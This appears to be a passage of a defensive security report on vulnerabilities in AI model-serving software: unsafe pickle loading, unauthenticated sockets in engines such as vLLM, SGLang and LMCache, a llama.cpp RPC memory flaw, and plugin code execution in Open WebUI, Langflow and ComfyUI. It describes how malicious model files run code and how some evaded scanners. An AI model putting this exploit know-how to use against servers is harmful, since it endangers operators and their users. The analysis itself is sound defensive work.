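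A program that retries without restrictions after a restricted loader refuses a file can keep old models working, but it will also run the malicious files that the restriction was meant to stop. SGLang's tokenizer loader had the same weakness when it retried with `trust_remote_code` on.

Both pickle flaws affect SGLang versions up to 0.5.15, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026) and Enginsight's *CVE-2026-15969* (2026). Neither record lists a fixed version, and 0.5.15 may have been the newest release when analysts wrote the entries. On 16 October, OffSeq still listed version 0.5.22 as vulnerable to a debugging flaw that closely matches another flaw in CERT/CC's July notice, so later releases had apparently not fixed every flaw in that notice. As of December 2026, operators should treat both pickle flaws as unpatched unless SGLang's developers confirm a fix for the version they run.

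CERT/CC recommends keeping the service off untrusted networks and disabling unused API addresses. For the tokenizer flaw, AI Alert's *CVE-2026-7669* recommends a gateway that accepts only model names on the operator's own list. This check would probably help with CVE-2026-15976 too, since it would stop a stranger from choosing the repository.

### Two loaders that claimed to be safe

Digregorio and colleagues compared the security claims of five popular machine-learning frameworks and five hubs with what their software did. Some developers acknowledged the risk, including TensorFlow's, who describe their SavedModel format as insecure for untrusted models. Of the five hubs, only Hugging Face documented any scanning.

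Two tools that restore a complete model were presented as secure: the "safe mode" of Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, Hugging Face's tool for saving models made with the scikit-learn library. Skops's documentation did warn that the tool was still in development and might have unresolved security problems.

Both tools describe a model's structure in JSON instead of pickle. JSON cannot run by itself, but these files name the Python classes and functions that make up the model, and the loader then finds and calls them. A pickle reader does much the same, so safety depends on how well the loader checks the names. The researchers studied both loaders' source code by hand and built model files that ran commands when loaded. They found six ways to do this:

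| Flaw | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | A model could name a function from outside Keras as one of its layers | Version 3.9 restricts imports to trusted modules, mainly Keras's own |
| Keras, CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | A model could use Keras's own functions to download files or switch safe mode off | Keras checks the type of imported objects and blocks several internal functions |
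| Keras, CVE-2025-9905 | Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting for files in its older HDF5 format | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to these files |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54413 | Skops checked an object's declared type but not which of its attributes the model used | Version 0.12.0 checks the real type and shows the attribute to the user |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54412 | Skops checked a module name that the loader then ignored | Version 0.12.0 accepts only the module that the loader uses |
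| Skops, CVE-2025-54886 | When creating a model's description page, Skops silently switched to a pickle-based loader for files not in its own format | Version 0.13.0 requires the user's permission |

The second row is an example of the attack that the PickleBall paper could not rule out. After the first fix, Keras had an allowlist, and the new exploit used only functions on it. An allowlist that covers most of a large library includes many functions that nobody has checked for misuse.

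Skops's maintainers worked with the researchers on all three fixes. Google's security team, which coordinates reports for Keras, marked the HDF5 flaw "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. "Models are code", the team wrote in one exchange. The researchers then contacted Keras's own developers, who fixed the flaw.

These fixes protect only people who upgrade. After version 3.9 came out, Keras 2 releases from 2023 still had far more downloads than most Keras 3 releases. A format like ONNX, which describes a model as a graph of operations from a limited set, would leave less to check. But many scikit-learn models cannot be converted to ONNX, and scikit-learn's documentation recommends it only for running models, not for training them further.

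### What scanners catch

Scanners try to identify malicious files before anyone loads them. ClamAV, a general antivirus program, looks for the signatures of known malware. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling read a pickle's instructions without running them and look for suspicious functions. Other scanners load the model in isolation and watch what it does.

Kellas and colleagues, and later Ali and Case, tested various tools on the same 336 models. For the two restricted loaders in the table, a false alarm means the loader refused a harmless model.

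| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed, of 84 | False alarms, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Reads the file | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Reads the file | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Reads the file | 2 | 91 |
| Fickling | Reads the file | 82 | 252 |
| ModelTracer | Runs the model | 40 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model | 37 | 0 |
| `weights_only` | Restricts loading | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Restricts loading | 0 | 51 |

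Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, loads and runs a model, records the model's requests to the operating system, and compares them with 195 attack patterns. One pattern is reading a private key and then sending data to an outside address. Half of the scans took 12.3 seconds or less, which is fast enough for a hub to check new uploads.

In 23 of its 37 misses, the supposedly malicious code ran but only did something harmless, such as printing a message, so a tool that looks for harm was arguably right to ignore it. Four files failed to run properly, and one contained no attack. The other nine needed Windows or a Python package that the test machine lacked. These are the most worrying, because a real attacker can also write code that works only on the intended victim's kind of machine. Code that waits for a particular input, or checks whether it is in a virtual machine, could also escape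 detection.

Scanners that read files did worse on models found in the wild. Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan detected 29% of these, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. One of the 41, which gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine, had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. These detection rates exclude any malicious models that ModelShield missed.

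The highest detection rates also come with the most false alarms. ModelAudit flagged 36% of the harmless models in the earlier test, which included many unusual ones. Even if its rate on ordinary uploads were a hundredth of that, it would raise about 380 false alarms among the 105,000 Hugging Face models in Ali and Case's scan, while catching 38 malicious models. Users who see ten false alarms for every real one will probably ignore the scanner's warnings.

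Attackers can also test their files against public scanners before uploading them. Pradhan and colleagues made 3,000 malicious models using three versions of an attack, and the public versions of PickleScan and ModelScan flagged none. Fickling flagged all of them, but also 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models, so its warnings barely distinguished malicious models from harmless ones. ModelTracer caught 89% of the malicious models. On Hugging Face, the version of the attack that replaced an allowlisted module got past all five scanners. All three versions required the victim to install a package or download an extra file. Two also required the victim to load the model with `weights_only` off.

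### When "safe" means unchecked

A scanner can do harm if people treat the absence of a warning as proof of safety. Several weeks after the CVEs became public, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded exploits for the six flaws they had found to Hugging Face, with its permission. Three were labelled "Unsafe", and the scan of a fourth never finished. The other two, both in Skops's format, were labelled "Safe".

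None of the hub's scanners supported that format. One reported "No issue" and another "not a model", and the hub counted both results as a pass in its overall label. PickleScan also skipped a malicious pickle because its file name ended in `.skops`, but recognised the same file when it had a more usual name. Harmless Keras models were labelled "Unsafe" because they contained a Lambda layer, which can hold custom code.

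Names and labels like these affect how people judge risk. Digregorio and colleagues showed short loading scripts to 53 people with experience of sharing or loading models. On a ten-point scale, their average comfort rose from 4.5 with Keras's safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to eight. For PyTorch's more plainly named `weights_only`, comfort rose only from 5.9 to 7.0, although it is the stricter of the two. Of the 53, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub such as Hugging Face, where two of the exploits had passed as safe. The sample was small and recruited partly through social media, so these results are only a rough guide to what practitioners believe.

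Operators can combine these measures, because they fail in different places:

| Substitute | What it stops | What it leaves open | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors files only | Code hidden in the weights file | Custom model code, tokenizer code, templates and pickles in network requests | Use of models published only as pickle |
| Conversion in a throwaway machine | Theft from the operator's other machines | Altered weights and flaws in the isolation | Models that need more than tensors |
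| `weights_only` | Calls to functions outside a short list | Libraries and fallbacks that switch it off | Some models in 15% of popular pickle-only repositories |
| PickleBall's policy for each library | Calls that the library's models do not need | Harmful combinations of permitted functions | About 20% of harmless models in its test |
| Denylist | Attacks that use listed functions | Every dangerous function not on the list | Harmless models that use listed functions |
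| Scanner that reads files | Attacks it recognises | New techniques and unsupported formats | Harmless models, if the operator blocks whatever it flags |
| Scanner that runs models | Harmful behaviour during the test | Code that waits for another machine or input | Little, apart from a short delay |

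## Why do serving engines run commands from any machine that can reach them?

A serving engine that runs as several processes has to pass messages between them. Many engines do this through network ports that require no login, and they use pickle to decode whatever arrives. Their developers expected only the engine's own parts to connect. If an attacker's machine can reach the port, a single message can run commands on the server, even if the operator accepts only safe model files.

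### Why one model runs on many machines

The weights of a large model may not fit in one GPU's memory, so the engine divides them among several GPUs, sometimes in different machines. The GPUs have to exchange intermediate results for every token.

Some operators also divide the work by stage. An engine can process all the tokens of a prompt together but has to generate the answer one token at a time, and the two jobs use a GPU differently. In disaggregated serving, one group of machines processes prompts and has to send the results, the KV cache, to another group that generates the answers.

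This cache holds a key vector and a value vector for every token at each layer of the model, as *Introducing the Valkey Large Object Module* (Subbarao, McGehee and colleagues, 2026) explains. The model uses these vectors to calculate how much attention to give each earlier token when it processes later ones. GPU memory is too small to keep every cache, so operators move some to the host's ordinary memory and some to a store that all their GPU servers share. Loading a saved cache can be much faster than computing it again. *PolarKV* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a shared cache sold by Alibaba Cloud cut the wait for the first token by up to 80%.

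LMCache, which manages such caches, can run inside the engine or as a separate server. If it runs inside, an engine crash can wipe out the cache. *Understanding LMCache MP Mode Transfer Paths* (Chen and Lin, 2026) gives this as the reason for the separate server, known as multiprocess mode. In this mode the cache survives an engine restart, but the two programs need a connection.

### Why the parts exchange Python objects

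Two processes normally cannot read each other's memory, so the engine and the cache server need a way to transfer data. Chen and Lin describe three methods that LMCache used in June 2026. With Nvidia GPUs, the engine sends a small handle that lets the cache server read the GPU's memory directly, and the data is copied twice on its way into the cache. On other hardware, both programs can use a shared area of ordinary memory, which takes as few as one copy. If the cache doesn't fit there, the engine pickles the data and sends the bytes through ZeroMQ, and the server unpickles them. This takes four copies but works on any hardware, so LMCache used it as the fallback.

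Pickle is also convenient for programmers. ZeroMQ's Python library has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step, so a developer can send almost any Python object without designing a message format. *ShadowMQ*, a report by the security company Oligo (Lumelsky, 2025), notes that documentation rarely warns about the risks of such functions.

Developers left out authentication because they assumed the engines would run on a private network. ZeroMQ can encrypt connections and check who is at the other end, but only if a developer sets this up. This step seems unnecessary if every machine on the network is trusted. Lumelsky also writes that AI developers put performance first.

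The assumption can fail even when the operator is careful. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a vLLM feature that used a PyTorch port to communicate between machines. An operator could give PyTorch a private address, but PyTorch used it only when connecting to other machines and still listened on every network interface. vLLM's developers added a workaround that makes PyTorch listen only on the private address.

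### How a message becomes a command

An attack begins with a socket, an endpoint for network connections, on a routable address chosen by either the operator or the software. vLLM's integration with Mooncake, a system for moving caches between machines, opened sockets on every network interface. According to Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration*, operators could not restrict them to a private network. OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025), a second advisory on the same integration, lists a severity score of 10.0. LMCache's score is 9.8, and the difference reflects an assumption in the vLLM rating that damage spreads beyond the flawed component. Servers that did not use Mooncake were not vulnerable.

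The engine accepts messages from any machine that connects to it. It doesn't require a password or key, so it cannot distinguish its own workers from an intruder.

Finally, the engine unpickles the message. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes how LMDeploy, a serving engine from the InternLM project, unpickled each message in versions from 0.9.2 up to 0.16.0 and only then checked that the result was the expected type of request. By then, any code in the message had already run. LMDeploy could not have made this check earlier, because a program doesn't know an object's type until pickle has rebuilt it. An engine has to verify the sender before it decodes the bytes, or use a format that cannot run code.

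KTransformers, an engine that runs large models partly on ordinary processors, went through the same sequence. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) reports that in versions up to 0.5.3, its scheduler listened on all network interfaces, required no login and unpickled whatever it received.

### The LMCache flaw

LMCache's flaw, CVE-2026-105192, was in the separate cache server. Most of the message data was in MessagePack, a compact format that contains no instructions, but one kind of field contained pickle. The Hacker News reported that the server unpickled this field while reading the message's arguments, before checking the message's type. A single message was therefore enough to run an attacker's code.

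The unpickling code was in the file that wraps memory handles for sending. Each wrapper contains a handle and a description of the data, including its shape and number type. A plain data format can hold all of that, so the developers probably chose pickle for convenience rather than speed.

The flaw affected every release from 0.3.9, published in October 2025, through 0.5.5. It was also in the test versions of 0.5.6 and the development branch, so operators could not escape it by switching to unreleased code. Their exposure depended on how they ran LMCache:

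| Set-up | Who could send the server a message |
|---|---|
| LMCache inside a single vLLM process | Nobody, because LMCache opened no port |
| Separate server with default settings | Programs on the same machine |
| Separate server on a routable address | Any machine that could reach the port |

Operators needed the last set-up to share a cache across several machines. The project's Kubernetes example also used it and ran a cache server on each machine in the cluster, so an operator who copied the example opened a port on all of them. In the official container images, a successful attacker had root privileges from the start.

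When JFrog published the flaw on 7 October 2026, it advised operators not to give the server a routable address and to keep the port on the local machine or a trusted cluster network. It warned that a firewall reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because any machine that can still connect can run code. JFrog didn't explain how to tell whether someone had already attacked a server. Some servers could have been exposed for a year by then, and their operators had to decide without evidence whether to rebuild them.

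In the corrected version, 0.5.6, the server accepts only certain types of MessagePack data, according to a record OffSeq published on 16 October. The example deployment now listens on localhost, which suggests that it never needed to listen more widely, and the containers no longer run as root. The messages also have a new layout, so operators presumably have to upgrade the cache server at the same time as the engines that use it.

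The changes OffSeq lists do not include a login. With those changes, an outsider who can reach the port can no longer send pickled code, but may still be able to send ordinary requests to the cache.

LMCache may have other flaws of this kind. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user filed six more reports. Some alleged that outsiders could read customers' cached data, or that several network services ran commands without a login. As of 7 October, the maintainers had not confirmed any of them. vuln.today lists a separate flaw, with a score of 9.3, that lets attackers run code through LMCache's internal web interface without logging in, but only if the operator has enabled the interface and made it reachable over a network.

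### How copied code spread the flaw

In 2024, Oligo's researchers found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models, unpickled messages from ZeroMQ sockets that required no login. Meta fixed this in October 2024, and Oligo then searched other AI software for the same mistake. On 13 November 2025, Oligo's Avi Lumelsky reported nearly identical code in several serving engines and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

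Some of the developers had copied the vulnerable code. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang. Lumelsky doesn't show that vLLM's code came from Meta, although The Hacker News described Meta's flaw as the root cause. Different programmers could easily have chosen the same convenient function, so Meta's Llama Stack may just be where Oligo first noticed the problem.

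Copying code makes a flaw harder to eliminate because a patch to the original doesn't reach the copies. Each project has to learn of the problem and fix its own version. In November 2025, the results were mixed:

| Software | What the developers did | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON | Fixed |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender has a secret key | Fixed in version 0.18.2 |
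| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with MessagePack | Fixed |
| vLLM | Made the newer V1 engine the default | Old V0 engine not fixed |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes | Partly fixed |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | Released no fix | Not fixed |

Lumelsky counts vLLM among the fixed projects, but The Hacker News points out that its developers only steered users away from the flawed engine.

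SGLang's problems continued into 2026, when Orca Security reported more pickle flaws and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) listed another socket without a login.

Sarathi-Serve's flaw had no CVE when Lumelsky wrote, so a tool that checks installed software against lists of CVEs would have missed it. Operators should assume the flaw is still there unless they find a fix in the code.

Oligo also searched the internet for the distinctive bytes that ZeroMQ sends when it opens a connection. It found thousands of unencrypted sockets, some of which clearly belonged to working AI servers. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and not all of it unpickles messages, so this total doesn't measure how many engines are vulnerable. But it shows that operators expose such sockets to the public internet, which the developers never intended.

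Other projects made the same mistake even after it was publicized in one project. LMCache introduced its flaw in version 0.3.9, which came out a year after Meta's patch.

### A patched error behind an open port

An engine can have this problem without using pickle. llama.cpp has an optional RPC server, which lets one machine hand part of a model's calculations to another. The server is written in C and C++, which let a program write outside the memory set aside for a task if a programmer forgets to check the limits. An attacker who controls such a write can sometimes make the program run their code.

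CVE-2026-137567, made public on 26 November 2026, is an error of this type. In one unusual case, the RPC server skipped its check and could write to memory it should not have touched. Anyone who could reach the port could use this to crash the server or run code on it. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) lists builds b11450 to b12657 as affected. Build b12658, released on 24 November, fixed the flaw. People who run llama.cpp on a single machine and have never started the RPC server are unaffected.

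Faisal reports a score of 9.8, while ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists 9.3 on the newer version of the scale. Nobody had reported an attack by 27 November, and the flaw was not in KEV, CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities known to be exploited.

The patch added the missing check, but the RPC server still has no built-in login. Its documentation calls it "fragile and insecure" and tells users never to run it on an open network. According to Faisal, this was the third critical flaw in the component in about five weeks. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) describes a flaw from earlier in the year, a missing memory check that the developers fixed in build b8492. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026) describes another, in builds before b8585, that let attackers use memory the server had already released.

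At least one of these repairs may have been too narrow. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) describes an August report that the fix in b8492 rejected one bad value but left other fields in the same message unchecked. GitHub closed the report automatically because nobody had acted on it. The flaw has a much lower score, 6.9, and the entry lists no fixed build.

Upgrading removes the known errors, but any machine that can reach the port can exploit the next one. Requiring a login would greatly reduce the number of people who could exploit such errors, though it would not prevent the errors themselves. Since llama.cpp's developers regard the RPC server as a proof of concept, operators should leave the server off unless they need to spread a model over several machines.

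### What a real repair takes

The most important change is to replace pickle with a data-only message format such as JSON or MessagePack. Decoding a message in one of these formats produces only numbers, text and lists, which the receiver can check before acting on them. The developers decide which fields a message may have, and the receiver rejects anything else.

This takes more programming work, because developers have to define every kind of message and write code to convert special objects such as memory handles. It doesn't have to slow the engine down. In LMCache, the pickle route made the most copies, and a program can send a tensor as raw numbers with a short description of its shape and type, much as safetensors stores it on disk.

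Compatibility is often the harder problem. If a new version changes the message format, old and new processes may not be able to read each other's messages. Operators who normally upgrade one machine at a time may have to stop the whole service or run a second set of machines during the upgrade. Developers can make this easier by supporting both formats for a while, but a server remains vulnerable as long as it accepts pickle.

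A data-only format doesn't control who can send messages or guarantee that their contents are sensible. LMDeploy's pickle flaw affected only versions before 0.16.0. But in November 2026, OffSeq listed another flaw in LMDeploy's disaggregated serving, present in versions up to 0.18.0, that lets an outsider use up the server's memory without logging in. Ordinary data can also cause a crash. Before version 0.30.0, one badly formed value in a request could stop a vLLM engine that used LMCache's separate server.

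The engine therefore also needs authentication. Nvidia chose an HMAC, a short code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. Before decoding the message, the receiver must compute the code again with the same key and reject the message if the two codes differ. An HMAC blocks senders who don't have the key, but if the engine still uses pickle, an intruder who takes over one worker and finds the key can run code on the others. Using a data-only format with the HMAC prevents this.

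Operators then have to give every process the key and replace it if it leaks. The time each check takes is also proportional to the size of the message. A processor that checks 2 GB per second would take about 2 microseconds for a 4 KB message, which is negligible, but a tenth of a second for a 200 MB cache entry, which matters in a system meant to shorten the wait for the first token.

To hide messages from someone who can read the network traffic, the engine needs encryption, which an HMAC doesn't provide. One option is TLS, the protocol that protects websites, which can also authenticate both sides if each has a certificate. TLS is easy to justify for the small messages that coordinate the work, but harder for the caches. Subbarao and colleagues designed their store to use RDMA, in which network cards move data between machines' memory with little help from the processor. Much of that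 advantage is lost if the processor has to encrypt everything first, so fast systems may need network hardware that does the encryption.

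## What can plugins and user-supplied code do inside a model server?

Some model-hosting software runs its users' code by design, because its developers can't anticipate everything people will want it to do. One customer may need the model to follow an unusual rule when it picks words. Another may want it to look up orders in a company database, which requires a tool (a function the model can call). Artists build workflows from processing steps written by different programmers, and engineers write scripts that resize images or clean up text before the model receives them.

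Plugins and user-supplied code normally run in the server's own process. Python puts no barrier between a plugin and the program that loads it, so the plugin can read the same files, use the same passwords and open the same network connections. Corgea's *Missing workspace.tools Authorization Check on Tool Update Endpoint* lists the consequences for Open WebUI, a web interface organisations install so staff can chat with models. In the default container, a tool's code runs as root and can read every user's chats, the server's secret key and the keys for outside model services. It can also contact other services on the internal network.

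### SGLang's custom logit processor

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and the engine turns these scores into probabilities. A token's probability is *e* raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all tokens. If there were only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%.

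A logit processor changes the scores of possible tokens before they are converted into probabilities. The example in SGLang's *Sampling Parameters* sets one token's logit to 0 and all the others to minus infinity, which gives the chosen token a probability of 100%. A more useful processor enforces a thinking budget, which limits how many tokens a reasoning model can write as intermediate steps before it answers.

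SGLang lets a client send its own processor with a request, so the client can try a new rule without asking the operator to restart the server. The client writes the processor as a Python class, and SGLang's library converts an instance of it to text for the request. SGLang presumably uses dill, an extension of pickle, because it can store the class's code. Ordinary pickle would store only the class's name, which is useless if the server doesn't have that class.

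The server rebuilds the object with dill without checking it first, the flaw recorded as CVE-2026-7304. As with any pickle, an attacker's code can run during the rebuild. But a safer message format would not fix this feature, because the engine would still call the client's processor as it generates each token.

Antiproof, which found the flaw, scored it 9.8, assuming the attacker needs no login. Requiring an API key would keep strangers out, but any customer with a key could still run commands on a server shared with other customers.

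The option is off by default, but SGLang's documentation recommended it for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4, two popular model families. SGLang's guide to GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 uses it to set a thinking budget of 512 tokens. The guide's sample command for speculative decoding, a technique for generating text faster, also turns the option on without explaining why. An operator who copied that command to generate text faster would also have let clients run code. On 22 June 2026, five weeks after the flaw became public, another SGLang page still had instructions to turn the option on for GLM-4.5.

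Other software can also turn on this SGLang option. Nvidia's *Logits Processing* describes a test setting in Dynamo, a program that manages serving engines. The setting makes the model answer "Hello world!" and turns on the SGLang option in order to do this.

CERT/CC and Antiproof disagree about which servers are at risk. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) describes the risk as limited to servers that run SGLang's multimodal generation mode, which produces images and video. Antiproof lists only two conditions: the option is on, and the attacker can send generation requests. Antiproof is probably right, since SGLang's own example turns the option on for a text-only Llama model. Servers that generate only text may therefore be at risk too.

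The affected versions are also unclear. MITRE's *CVE-2026-7304* (2026), the official record, lists only version "5.10", a number SGLang has never used. GCVE's *GHSA-36m8-w8qf-g76p* (2026), a copy of GitHub's advisory, lists versions 0.4.1.post7 to 0.5.12. A tool that compares installed versions with the official record could miss every vulnerable server.

CERT/CC reported on 18 May 2026 that the flaw had no patch. PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026) describes the main changes in SGLang 1.0.0, released on 4 December. Administrative requests now need a separate key, but the key does not protect ordinary generation requests, which can carry a processor. Two other security fixes missed the release, and neither concerns this flaw. As of 5 December 2026, operators should assume that the option still lets clients run code unless SGLang's developers confirm otherwise.

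### Custom rules without a client's code

vLLM offers custom processors too, but accepts them only from the operator. According to vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, the engine loads them when it starts and cannot add more afterwards. A request can contain settings for a processor, such as the number of a token, but no code. The processor can check these settings and reject a bad request before it reaches the model.

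However, every new rule requires a restart. The operator also has to trust each processor completely, because it handles requests from many customers together and has access to the tokens in all of them. vLLM reuses the memory slot of a finished request, so a processor that accidentally leaves the slot unreset could apply one customer's setting to the next. vLLM also loads every installed package that registers a processor, even if the operator didn't name it at startup.

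Clients can set a thinking budget without supplying their own code. PaddlePaddle's *Thinking Budget*, part of the documentation for Baidu's machine-learning software, describes a setting that takes a number of tokens. Clients who want more than a limit, such as a closing sentence before the model stops thinking, can use a processor already on the server.

SGLang could do the same. Its package already includes the thinking-budget processor for GLM, so a request would need only the processor's name and a number. SGLang also lets clients control the form of an answer with a JSON schema, a regular expression or a grammar, all of which are data rather than code. Clients need to send Python only for rules that none of these can express.

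### Who may add code to other systems

Langflow is a visual editor for building AI applications out of components. ComfyUI does much the same for image generation, and its building blocks are called nodes. Triton is Nvidia's general-purpose model server, and its Python backend runs models and preprocessing scripts written in Python. They differ mainly in whom they allow to add code:

| Software | What people add | Who may add it | Where it runs |
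|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | Logit processors | Any client, if the operator has turned the option on | The engine |
| vLLM | Logit processors | The operator, at startup | The engine |
| Open WebUI | Functions and Tools | Administrators; other users may add Tools if they have a permission that is off by default | The web server |
| Langflow | Components | Every signed-in user before version 1.13.2, and only superusers from then on, unless the operator changes the default | The Langflow server |
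| ComfyUI | Nodes | The person who installed it, and in practice anyone else who can reach its installer | The ComfyUI server |
| Triton | Python models and scripts | Anyone who can write to the model folder that Triton loads from | Often a separate process |

The Open WebUI *Security Policy* equates permission to create Tools with "giving shell access to the server", meaning the ability to run any command there. Open WebUI's developers close reports that Tools or Functions can run code, because these features are meant to do so.

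In January 2026, the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and publishes vulnerability reports, nevertheless listed the code that loads Tools as a flaw. Open WebUI's *CVE-2026-0766* (2026) records a severity score of 8.8 and the developers' objection that the supposed attacker already had permission to run code. The Zero Day Initiative agreed and withdrew the CVE on 2 September.

Langflow's *Block custom components* explains that any ordinary user of a shared server can write a component and have the server run it, and calls this "expected behavior of the custom-component feature, not a defect". Langflow does not isolate users of the same server from each other, so one user's component can read another user's data. According to a newer version of the documentation, Langflow restricts custom code to superusers by default from version 1.13.2, including on existing installations that upgrade. The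 developers evidently decided that the old default was too permissive for shared servers.

ComfyUI's *Security Policy* assumes that one person runs the program on their own computer. The developers trust anyone who can open its web address and treat custom nodes like any other software the user chooses to install. They would accept a report that a workflow made only of built-in nodes could run an attacker's code, but not a report of a flaw in a third-party node. Snyk's *Hacking ComfyUI Through Custom Nodes* points out that nodes can add their own web addresses to the server, so a flaw in one node may be open to attack over the network.

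Triton doesn't accept new models while running unless the operator enables this. Nvidia's *Secure Deployment Considerations* warns that anyone who can then add a model may be able to run code, and that Triton provides no security sandbox for it. The ability to run code through a model also makes other flaws more serious. In 2024, Protect AI found a way to write files to a Triton server and realised that the Python backend would let an attacker use this to run code.

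### Missing checks and malicious plugins

A patch can help when software lets the wrong person add or run code. In Open WebUI, users needed the Tools permission to create a Tool but not to edit one. If a colleague shared a Tool for editing, a user without that permission could replace its code, and the server would run it. The advisory for CVE-2026-45395 recommends requiring the permission for code changes while still letting collaborators edit the Tool's name and description, which should have little effect on honest users.

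Settings meant to block code execution sometimes fail. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2698* reports that any signed-in Open WebUI user could run Python in an attached Jupyter container even after an administrator had turned code execution off. Version 0.8.12 added the missing check. Langflow's setting for blocking custom components also had a gap (CVE-2026-9135). According to IBM, it checked a component's main source code but not other fields that could hold Python files. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-9135* (2026) lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as affected.

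ComfyUI-Manager, an extension that installs nodes, had similar problems. Doyensec's *ComfyUI Manager RCE via Custom Node Install* describes how someone without a login could bypass the extension's list of approved nodes before version 3.31. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2422*, attackers could change the extension's security settings through the web interface before version 3.38.

None of these repairs would stop a malicious plugin that the operator has chosen to install. Between 17 and 19 October 2025, somebody published two malicious node packs in ComfyUI's official registry. An automated scanner flagged them on 21 October, and a maintainer confirmed the malware and banned the packs that evening. By then, people had downloaded them 790 times, according to Comfy Org's *Upscaler-4K Malicious Node Pack Post Mortem*. ComfyUI had no bug to fix, since it had loaded the nodes as designed. Removing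 a pack from the registry doesn't remove the malware from computers that have already run it.

A plugin written in good faith can also contain a flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-21576* (2024) gives the maximum severity score of 10.0 to a flaw in ComfyUI-Bmad-Nodes, a pack that ran text from a workflow as Python. An attacker could hide code in a workflow, and the code would run when someone with the pack installed ran that workflow. A patch has to come from the pack's author, who may have stopped maintaining it.

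### What each restriction costs

The simplest restriction is to let only administrators install code. Users can still run approved plugins, but have to ask for new ones. This can be very disruptive. Under Langflow's new default, ordinary users lose the built-in Python Interpreter and the ability to write components. Any of their existing applications that contain custom code stop working until an administrator has reviewed and installed that code.

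This restriction depends on how well the software protects administrator accounts. OSV's *GHSA-cm35-v4vp-5xvx* describes how an attacker could steal an administrator's login token in Open WebUI 0.6.33 and use it to create a Function. Mondoo's *GHSA-74h3-cxq7-vc5q* describes another attack through a note that the attacker and the administrator were both editing. The restriction also fails if a server accepts a default master key, as some of the LiteLLM servers that Shriki scanned did.

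Administrators can review plugins before installing them, but this slows updates and leaves fewer plugins to choose from. Popular plugins need review too, since Open WebUI's *Community Plugins* warns that even the plugins it highlights are unaudited. Comfy Org bans nodes that run text as code or install packages while running, which makes review easier but rules out some legitimate designs. A digital signature proves who published a plugin and that nobody has altered it since, which protects users from tampered copies. However, the person who uploaded the malicious node packs could have signed them too.

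Running plugins in a separate process can contain a malicious one, provided the process has its own restricted account, no access to the server's secrets and only a few permitted requests to the server. The plugin then loses direct access to the server's data and the model's memory. This hardly affects a tool that looks up an order, because it exchanges only a little text with the server. Open WebUI recommends an external service for tools that need strong isolation.

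Logit processors are much harder to move into a separate process. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and four bytes per logit, each request has 0.6 MB of scores at every step. A server that handles 100 requests together at 30 steps a second would have to send 1.8 GB a second to the other process and receive as much back. The engine would also have to wait for the result before choosing the next tokens.

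Triton's Python backend runs model code in a separate process, but this does not by itself sandbox the code, which can use whatever files, credentials and network access that process has. The connection between the processes can also have flaws. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* reported that an error message revealed the name of the shared memory area through which Triton and the backend communicated. Triton then let outsiders use that name to read and change the area's contents, which could lead to a takeover of the server. Nvidia fixed this in version 25.07, released in August 2025. Another flaw in the same shared memory, which could crash the server, remained until version 25.08, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23329* (2025).

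Operators also need to check which code a sandbox covers and what the sandbox can reach. Langflow has a sandbox setting for its Python Interpreter, but custom components run in the main server process before Langflow checks that setting. Open WebUI's Jupyter container kept code out of the web server but could still reach the other services on the internal network.

A restricted runtime such as WebAssembly gives a plugin its own block of memory and only the functions that the server provides. The plugin cannot open files or network connections unless the server provides a way to do so or the runtime has a flaw. This works well for short rules that process text or numbers. But many Python packages rely on compiled code that won't run there unchanged, and plugins normally lose direct use of the GPU. Most image-processing nodes would need a substantial rewrite.

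Some operators can do without plugins. Open WebUI has a switch that turns off Tools and Functions, and SGLang operators can leave custom logit processors off, though clients then lose SGLang's thinking budget for GLM. When a Langflow operator blocks custom components, the server ignores any code stored in an application and runs its own copy of each component. Applications built from standard components keep working, but those with a component the server doesn't recognise will not run. Langflow's developers describe the block as a beta feature and advise against making it the only safeguard.

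## What happens when the makers say the flaw is part of the design?

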